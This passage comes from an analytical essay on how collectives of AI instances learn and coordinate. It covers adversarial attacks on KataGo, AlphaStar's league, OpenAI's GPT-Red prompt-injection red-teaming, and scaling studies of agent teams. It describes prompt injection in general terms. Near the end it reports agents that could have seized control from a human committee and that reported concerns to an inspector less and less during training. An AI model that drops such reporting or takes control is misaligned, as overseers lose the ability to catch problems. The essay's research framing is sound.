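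After each of the nine rounds, the defender could usually beat that round's attacker and all the earlier ones, because its training data still included the old attacks. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, so a collective can readily learn to resist every attack it knows about. But an attacker needs only one attack that the collective doesn't know. A new attacker that had seen none of the nine rounds, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, beat the final defender in 81% of games when the defender used 512 search steps. Extra search helped a great deal against this particular attack, which won only 4% of games at 4,096 steps.

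KataGo also shows roughly how long a defence lasts. The first repair began in December 2022, and a retrained attacker won nearly half its games against the network of May 2023, five months later. These dates partly reflect the researchers' schedule. Retraining the attacker took the equivalent of 1,155 days on one graphics chip, which a hundred such chips could finish in less than 12 days.

Defences have failed in the same way elsewhere. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes battles in the video game StarCraft II where a defence collapsed after the number of attackers changed and the attackers retrained. Evidence from a small version of the bluffing game Liar's Poker points the other way. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), programs trained to exploit an early version of a player earned about 1.0 units per game, but only about 0.25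 against versions that had practised more against themselves. Self-play can apparently remove most weaknesses in a small game, but Go has far too many positions for that.

KataGo's contributors released stronger networks in March and April 2026. *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) adds experimental support for training transformers. Using transformers is unlikely to fix the weakness on its own, since the vision transformer also lost to the ring attack. It is unclear whether the newest networks would withstand a newly trained attacker.

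In July 2026 the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, won a three-game match against KataGo with a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points. Shin lost the first game badly. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin then changed plans and opened the second game with a long, well-studied sequence that left less of the board to fight over. Shin won that game by four and a half points. 권 (2026), in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, reports that Shin won the deciding game by eleven and a half. Three games with a head start prove little about KataGo's strength, but they show how much an opponent can learn from one defeat.

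### AlphaStar's league of opponents

DeepMind had tried a broader remedy in 2019, with a program called AlphaStar that played the full game of StarCraft II. Strategies in that game can beat one another in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors, so a program that trains only against its latest self may go round the circle without improving. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained a "league" of twelve programs instead:

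- Three *main agents* played against themselves and all past players in the league, and met the ones that beat them more often.
- Three *main exploiters* played only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- Six *league exploiters* looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

The exploiters restarted periodically to find new strategies. In a smaller version of the experiment, the main agents had a rating of 1,540 without exploiters, 1,693 with main exploiters and 1,824 with both kinds. A measure of how well the league resisted exploitation rose from 6% to 35% and then 62%. The finished AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players.

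Tests in the league also compared how much practice a program should spend on old opponents. Programs that played only their current selves reached a rating of 1,519, but on average won only 46% of games against the past version that troubled them most. Those that played all past versions equally won about 70% of such games, but were rated only 1,143. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that playing all past versions equally wastes games on opponents that are too weak or too strong to learn from. Programs that mixed self-play with games against their most troublesome past opponents forgot little and reached 1,540, so a collective can remember old tricks without losing much strength if it chooses which ones to practise.

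AlphaStar played its ranked games anonymously, so its human opponents could not study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how well it would play against people who faced it repeatedly. The researcher Dave Churchill told Garisto (2019) that AlphaStar was still vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before.

### Attacks on deployed language models

Language-model agents face opponents outside games. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file, hoping an agent will read and obey them. All copies of a model are vulnerable to the same injection, and a fix in the weights protects them all at once.

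*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers look for such attacks. Models trained on a limited set of known attacks learn to resist those patterns but, much like KataGo, stay vulnerable to attackers who adapt. OpenAI therefore trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, against a varied population of defending models that learned at the same time. The attacker earned a reward for a successful injection, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and still finishing their task. The training used about as much computing power as some of the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs.

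The results give another rough estimate of how long a defence lasts. Over about six months, OpenAI used earlier versions of the attacker to help train each new production model from GPT-5.2 onwards. GPT-Red still found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, up to GPT-5.5, so none of those defences held against the next attacker. GPT-5.6, which trained against GPT-Red itself, was OpenAI's most resistant model at the time, but Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved". These are the company's own tests, mostly with simulated private data, so they do not measure how often criminals succeed.

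One experiment measured how much an opponent learns from each encounter by comparing an attacking model's separate attempts with attempts it revised after seeing the previous result. With the same number of attempts, the model succeeded more often when it could see the results, and the advantage grew with the number of attempts. A collective that lets attackers try repeatedly and see the results therefore helps them find the next successful attack sooner.

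### What each reply costs in lost pooling

A collective can respond by running several different policies, so that one trick no longer works on every copy. Suppose it splits 1,000 instances into ten groups and trains each group's policy only on that group's experience. If a trick made for one policy works 6% as well on the others, about as in Go, attackers who target one policy do 15% of the damage they would do to identical copies. But with smaller pools, each instance can make up to 9.5 more avoidable errors a day, as in the earlier example of ten separate clusters. At that upper limit, the split is worthwhile only if attacks on identical copies would do more daily damage to each instance than about 11 errors would. The split might help very little against an opponent who understands the underlying weakness, as the human Go expert did.

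The ten policies could learn from all the records and differ only in how they train. That would keep most of the benefit of pooling, but the collective would have to train ten networks, and these may share more weaknesses because they learn from the same records. In AlphaStar's league, nine of the twelve programs existed only to find weaknesses, so they used three quarters of the training chips. According to *DiffFP* (2025), when the computing budget is limited, such a population fills with undertrained policies.

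Random behaviour makes a collective harder to predict. Suppose a guard can watch one of two doors, and pooled records show that thieves use the left door 80% of the time. A guard who always watches the left door catches 80% of them until they notice, and then none. A guard who picks a door at random, with equal chances, catches half of them however much they learn. But if the thieves never change their habits, the random guard catches 30 percentage points fewer than the one who follows the records. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) tries to recover this kind of loss in poker by training a program to recognise and exploit opponents' mistakes, but it assumes that those opponents do not adapt. Randomness also does little about errors that all the copies share. KataGo misjudged the ring, so choosing at random among the moves it rated highly would not have prevented its defeat.

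Faster updates help against both kinds of attacker in the model. If the collective of 100,000 sent out fixes in two hours instead of a day, its exposure would fall from 3% to 0.3% when attackers practise privately, and from 77% to 24% when they learn from encounters. But an update that uses only the last two hours' records has a twelfth as much data as a daily one, so its random error is about 3.5 times as large. It also leaves less time to test the fix or catch planted records. A narrow rule, like the one that stopped KataGo from passing too early, needs little data and can go out quickly, but the researchers who tested that rule then found the ring attack.

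## Whether learning gains outgrow coordination costs

We can use a small model to compare the gains from pooled learning with the costs of coordination as a collective grows. Its numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured all of them in one collective.

### A model of gains and costs

Suppose an instance that made no avoidable errors would do work worth V a day, net of chips and electricity. An instance that learns alone loses K a day to avoidable errors, and pooling experience among n instances reduces each one's loss to K × n^(−α), following the power law for experience. Coordination costs each instance about c × n a day if every instance communicates with every other, and about c × ln n in a hierarchy, where the number of levels grows with ln n.

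value per instance = V − K × n^(−α) − overhead

This value peaks where one more instance adds as much to each member's overhead as it saves in errors:

1. One more instance lowers each member's loss from errors by about α × K × n^(−α−1).
2. It raises each member's overhead by c if everyone talks to everyone, and by about c/n in a hierarchy.
3. Setting the saving equal to the cost gives n = (αK/c)^(1/(1+α)) if everyone talks to everyone, and n = (αK/c)^(1/α) in a hierarchy.

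With V = 100, K = 50, α = 0.4 and c = 0.001, value per instance peaks at 95.9 with about 1,200 instances if every instance talks to every other. In a hierarchy with c = 0.1, it peaks at 98.4 with about 570,000. In the first case c is the value lost per colleague, and in the second it is roughly the value lost per level of management, so the peaks don't show how much better a hierarchy is. The number of instances at which the hierarchy peaks is also very sensitive to c, and falls to 32 if c is 5 instead of 0.1.

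An owner who wants the most work in total would not stop at the peak. The 1,201st instance hardly changes the average and adds about 95 a day of its own. The total is n times the value per instance, and if everyone talks to everyone, it stops growing when:

V − (1 − α) × K × n^(−α) − 2cn = 0

With the same numbers, adding an instance stops producing a net gain at about 49,800 instances. One more would do work worth 49.5 a day, and its experience would save the others a total of 0.3. But each of the 49,800 others would spend 0.001 keeping up with it, for a total of 49.8, which cancels the gain.

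The next table gives this largest useful size for three kinds of overhead. Without pooling, every instance keeps losing 50 a day to errors.

| Overhead per instance | Value per instance peaks at | Largest useful size, no pooling | Largest useful size, pooling | Largest useful size, no avoidable errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 × n | 1,200 | 25,000 | 49,800 | 50,000 |
| 5 × ln n | 32 | 8,100 | 178 million | 178 million |
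| 0.1 × ln n | 570,000 | about 10^217 | about 10^434 | about 10^434 |

If everyone talks to everyone, pooling nearly doubles the largest useful size, but even perfect learning can't raise it above V/(2c), or 50,000, because learning adds at most K per instance while the overhead keeps rising. A hierarchy also has a limit for this reason, but it can be too large to matter in practice. If overhead per instance levels off below V − K, there is no limit even without pooling.

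The result changes if learning gains have no ceiling. When errors can keep falling toward zero, the length of task an instance can finish grows as n^α. If the value of its work grew the same way, as 50 × n^0.4, the largest useful size would rise to about 37 million with everyone talking to everyone, and a hierarchy would have no limit. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, Ege Erdil, who co-founded a company that aims to automate all work, gave Patel another reason V might rise. Twice as many chips can run twice as many copies and also train a better model for all of them. His co-founder Tamay Besiroglu pointed out in the same interview that a bigger economy also has more information to process, so c could rise along with V.

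Another assumption in the model is that instances coordinate with everyone whose experience they share, but they can share experience without coordinating. The T-shirt-folding robots learned from one another without dividing any work between them. Suppose 50,000 instances work in 1,000 separate teams of 50 and send all their records to one trainer. Each instance then loses 0.66 a day to errors and 0.05 to talking within its team, so it is worth 99.3 instead of about 49. The limit on size therefore applies to instances that work on the same job, and it depends on how much coordination the job requires.

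### What agent teams spend on coordination

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single language-model agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, including financial research, web browsing and software repair. All systems had the same total token budget. Overhead is the number of extra turns a team takes compared with a single agent, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response.

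| Structure | Turns per task | Overhead | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | none | 46.6% |
| Separate agents, answers combined at the end | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
| Agents that all debate with one another | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
| A coordinator with workers | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
| A coordinator, with workers who also talk | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

On average, the teams did no better than a single agent and took up to six times as many turns, but results varied widely by task. In financial research, agents could study company filings, news and operations separately, and a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. In a planning game where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

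The number of turns grew roughly as (n + 0.5)^1.724, so turns per agent grew as about n^0.72. This is slower growth than if every agent talked to every other, but much faster than in a hierarchy. The formula comes from small teams with very different structures, and its predictions of 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten are extrapolations. Kim and colleagues conclude that beyond three or four agents, each has too few tokens left for reasoning. This conclusion depends partly on the fixed token budget, but an owner who adds copies can also add tokens.

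Coordination grew more slowly in *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model with 120 billion weights to run small organisations, in which one copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists. On long software and trading tasks, coordination took 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight, a 2.5-fold rise as teams grew from two agents to nine. The share should have risen eightfold if every agent talked to every other, 3.2-fold if it grew logarithmically, and 1.8-fold if the agents formed a tree in which the number of links per agent levels off. The measured rise is strong evidence against the eightfold prediction for these teams. It falls between the other two predictions, so it doesn't show whether overhead levels off or keeps rising slowly.

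*COOP²* (2026) also points to moderate growth in communication as teams get larger. In a simulated survival game, teams of six exchanged nearly twice as many messages as teams of three in most settings, so the number per agent stayed about the same. Yet the larger teams did not reliably score higher, partly because agents got in one another's way while collecting resources. With GPT-5.4, the strongest model, communicating through a coordinator cut a three-agent team's score by about two thirds, because the agents already planned well on their own.

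*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026), the largest controlled comparison, had up to 1,024 agents rebuild well-known programs from scratch in six hours without internet access. With no coordinator, each agent claimed part of the work, posted its findings to a shared record and merged its code into a common version. The table shows the share of tests that the finished programs passed, including results for pandoc, which converts documents between formats.

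| Agents | Average of five programs | Pandoc |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | |
| 32 | 26.5% | |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | | 55.1% |

Each agent here had its own budget, which helps explain why the gains continued so far beyond four agents. The gains were small for the number of agents, though. On pandoc, the share of failed tests fell from 66% to 45%, an exponent of only about 0.06. Larger groups also got results sooner. On pandoc, 128 agents passed 30% of the tests within half an hour, while a single agent had not done so after two hours. The scores reflect both dividing the work and sharing findings, so they don't show how much pooling contributed.

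In the model's terms, such a group is past the peak in value per instance but still below its largest useful size. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports the same pattern: when the number of agents doubled from 10 to 20, most models completed more tasks in total, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2%. Other teams also grew past their largest useful size. On research and engineering problems that ran for up to 12 hours, Zarov and colleagues' organisations scored 0.198 with four specialists and 0.181 with eight, compared with 0.185 for a single agent, though these differences are small. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found that adding copies of one model did not steadily improve results, and attributes the decline to coordination.

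Some reports of an ideal team size don't measure whether learning gains outgrow coordination costs. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications and found that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight. But all the teams had the same applications to build, so larger teams split the same job among more agents. Total tokens kept rising with team size, and a single agent used the fewest. The token counts also don't measure how good the applications were.

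### Tasks that resist division

A task's own structure limits what any team can gain. If a share p of the work can proceed in parallel and the rest must happen in sequence, s workers can finish it faster by at most:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Amdahl's law, from the design of parallel computers, describes how the part of a task that can't be done in parallel limits the speedup from adding workers. If 95% of the work can be done in parallel, no number of workers can make the whole task more than 20 times as fast. If only half can, the limit is twice as fast.

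Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* by having teams of up to five copies of one model do 20 programming jobs. The median team was 1.36 times as fast as a single agent when the researchers assigned the jobs in advance, but only 0.88 times as fast when the agents divided the jobs among themselves. Agents wrote to the same file at the same time, overwrote one another's finished work and started jobs before the earlier steps were done. Self-organised teams failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4 for teams with assigned jobs. But they coped better with slow members, because a faster agent could take over unfinished work. On jobs that mostly had to happen in sequence, teams with assigned work used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent and were only 1.13 times as fast.

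Problems that require agents to combine information are harder still. In *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), each agent held one piece of the data, and the team had to find an answer that depended on all of it. The success rate with two agents was 15% to 49% lower than with a single agent that saw all the data. With 50 agents, it was 80% to 100% lower on the two harder kinds of problem. The agents often exchanged enough information but failed to put it together. The agents were open models from 2025 without special training for teamwork, so current models may do better.

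Very large groups can still do demanding work. Zarov and colleagues report that about 10,000 agents working at once produced OpenAI's proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But human researchers chose which version of the problem each group received and carried insights between groups. Nobody tried the problem with a single agent, so we can't tell how much the size of the group contributed.

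### Can shared lessons make coordination cheaper?

In the model, reducing coordination overhead raises the largest useful group size far more than further gains in skill do. If every copy talks to every other copy, removing every remaining avoidable error raises that size from 49,800 to 50,000. Halving c instead raises it to about 99,700.

Copies avoid one of the costs Brooks described, because nobody has to train a new copy. Shared knowledge can also shorten messages. An agent that knows how the company tests its software only needs to be told which test failed.

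Groups can also develop routines. In the pandoc project, two agents agreed that an author would update and test a piece of code, then send its exact version to a colleague to check and merge. Other agents adopted this procedure. After some failures, they had one colleague carry out the whole sequence. Zhan and colleagues present this as an example of self-organisation, but they don't measure how much time it saved.

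Training provides stronger evidence. Zarov and colleagues rewarded all members of an organisation for their joint result, and every copy used the same weights, so lessons about teamwork reached all of them. After training, organisations of nine beat a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, and their average score across all 16 was 3.6 percentage points higher. The same set-up lowered the scores of two models that had not had this training, each on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. The trained copies also learned to organise themselves differently. In software projects, the share of lead engineers among hires rose from about 1% to 11%, and other specialists consulted the lead's work 15 times as often as one another's.

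But with this training, organisations used more computing power for communication, and the text they wrote and read to review one another's work roughly tripled. The copies learned to get more out of coordination, so its benefit rose along with the computing power it required. A single agent with the same number of tokens also recovered about four fifths of the organisations' gain by thinking for longer. The organisations' main advantage was reaching similar scores about three times as fast.

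Some of the apparent benefit of cooperation may not depend on the other agents. Bertalanič and Fortuna replaced the answers that debating agents received with answers to unrelated questions. On arithmetic problems, this worked about as well as letting each agent review its own answer. They conclude that the improvement usually credited to debate comes from thinking again, which an agent can do without messages.

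A shared memory can save work when separate teams would otherwise repeat the same search or write the same code. *Learning to Share* (2026) describes parallel teams that reuse one another's intermediate results, while a trained program decides which results to store. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) notes that agents may also compete to write to the same store. Memory can also make a larger team unnecessary. In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), agents kept records of past tasks, general procedures drawn from them, and notes on which agent was good at what. Some smaller teams that reused their experience well did better than larger teams over a long series of tasks.

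Pooled lessons have less effect on the division of current work. A copy can learn from others that it should claim a file before editing it, but it still has to find out who has claimed the file today. In the programming teams that Mieczkowski and colleagues studied, all members of a team were copies of one model with the same training, yet they still overwrote one another's files. Learning also doesn't raise the limit that Amdahl's law sets on a team's speedup. If learning halves the time every step takes, a team and a single agent both finish in half the time, so the team's speedup over the single agent stays the same.

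Teams can become less useful as individual agents improve. Kim and colleagues found that teams brought little or no benefit once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, the most reliable pattern in their data. If pooling experience raises every copy above that level, it may be best for the copies to work separately and share only their lessons.

If experience improved coordination so that the cost per pair of instances fell as n^(−0.4), the overhead per instance would rise as n^0.6 instead of n. With the model's numbers, the largest useful size would increase from 49,800 to about 98 million instances. To remove the limit, the cost per pair would have to fall at least as fast as 1/n. No experiment has measured how this cost changes with experience.

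Easier coordination among copies can also mean more work for the people who supervise them. In one test by Zarov and colleagues, agents could have taken control from a human committee but never did at any stage of training. Early in training, agents in every run reported at least one concern to an independent inspector, but from the middle of training onwards they contacted the inspector or the committee in at most 7% of runs. The researchers suspect that reports fell because the training never rewarded reporting to outsiders. With fewer reports, people would have to find problems that the agents used to point out.

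### A smaller rival with more time

Experience depends on time as well as size. If each instance gathers r units of experience a day, a collective of n instances has:

D = n × r × t

after t days. A rival with a tenth of the instances reaches the same amount after ten times as long. For example, suppose a service becomes reliable enough to sell after 100,000 instance-days of experience. A collective of 1,000 instances gets there in 100 days and a collective of 100 in 1,000 days, so the larger one has the market to itself for almost two and a half years. The gap is shorter if the leader gathers experience faster than it can train on it.

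Such a lag matters most when the leader can use it to secure something lasting, such as long contracts or control of a scarce resource. In a military conflict, a lead of a few months might be enough. The lag matters much less if customers can switch easily, or if the leader soon reaches the floor, since the rival then eventually offers nearly the same quality.

The larger collective's advantage becomes permanent if experience expires. Suppose records in the same example lose all their value after a year because products and prices have changed. The smaller collective can then never hold more than 36,500 useful instance-days, so it never reaches 100,000. The larger one can hold up to 365,000.

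Human organisations show both patterns. In *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes* (1936), the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled, a power law with an exponent of 0.32, not far from the 0.4 for driving data. The saving depends on how many aeroplanes a factory has ever built, so a small factory can match a large one by working longer. The economist Kenneth Arrow made such learning part of a theory of growth in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962). In his theory, other firms also benefit from what one firm learns, so each firm invests less in gaining experience than would be best for the economy. A single owner of many copies has less of this problem, because it keeps the benefit of every copy's lessons.

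But people and organisations forget, and they pass on only part of what they know. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple studied American shipyards that all built the same type of cargo ship, the Liberty ship, during the Second World War. Yards that started later were more productive from the beginning, so they had learned from the earlier ones, but once running they gained little from what other yards went on to learn. They also estimated that knowledge faded by about a quarter a month, which would leave only 3% after a year without production. Peter Thompson, in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), used better data and found a much slower loss.

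If a shipyard with steady output loses a quarter of its experience each month, it never holds more than about four months' worth. A yard ten times as large always holds ten times as much, so the smaller one can't catch up by working longer. Copies of an AI system avoid much of what slowed learning between the shipyards, because they don't retire or change jobs, and they all have a lesson once it is in their weights. They still lose experience when the world changes or when new training overwrites old skills.

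Ownership affects what human organisations share, too. Eric Darr, Argote and Epple found in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (1995) that pizza shops learned from other shops with the same owner, but not from shops of the same brand with different owners. Competing AI companies may likewise keep their collectives' lessons to themselves. Each collective could then learn only from the experience its owner can pool, which may be far less than all copies gather.

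### Data as a lasting advantage

If anyone can copy skilled labour, a firm's knowledge and data may become its main protection against competitors. *What fully automated firms will look like* argues that General Motors could hire as many of Tesla's engineers as it liked and still lack Tesla's driving model and the driving data used to train it. Economists have studied how long such an advantage lasts.

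In *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (2023), Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright model competing firms whose products improve with customer data. A firm can pool data from many customers to improve the product for everyone, or use one customer's data to improve the product for that customer. A lead in pooled data is valuable while the leader is still improving quickly, but matters little once both firms have reached the flat part of the learning curve. Their earlier article, *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* (2020), contrasts smart thermostats, which need only a few days to learn a household's habits, with driver-assistance systems, where more data stays valuable because some situations are rare.

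Learning about individual customers also protects a firm, because a customer who switches supplier loses the benefit of what the old product had learned about them, even if the new product is just as good in general. A small collective with a detailed memory of its own customers could therefore keep them when a much larger rival competes for them.

*A Model of the Data Economy* (Maryam Farboodi and Laura Veldkamp, 2021) treats data as a by-product of business that helps firms forecast better. Better forecasts bring more business, which produces more data, so a small firm's returns can increase at first. Later they fall, because no forecast can be better than perfect. In their model, data alone cannot keep an economy growing forever, just as pooled experience cannot raise the value of an instance above V in the model of coordination costs. A firm that has learned nearly all it can from its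 data needs new products or new kinds of work to keep its lead.
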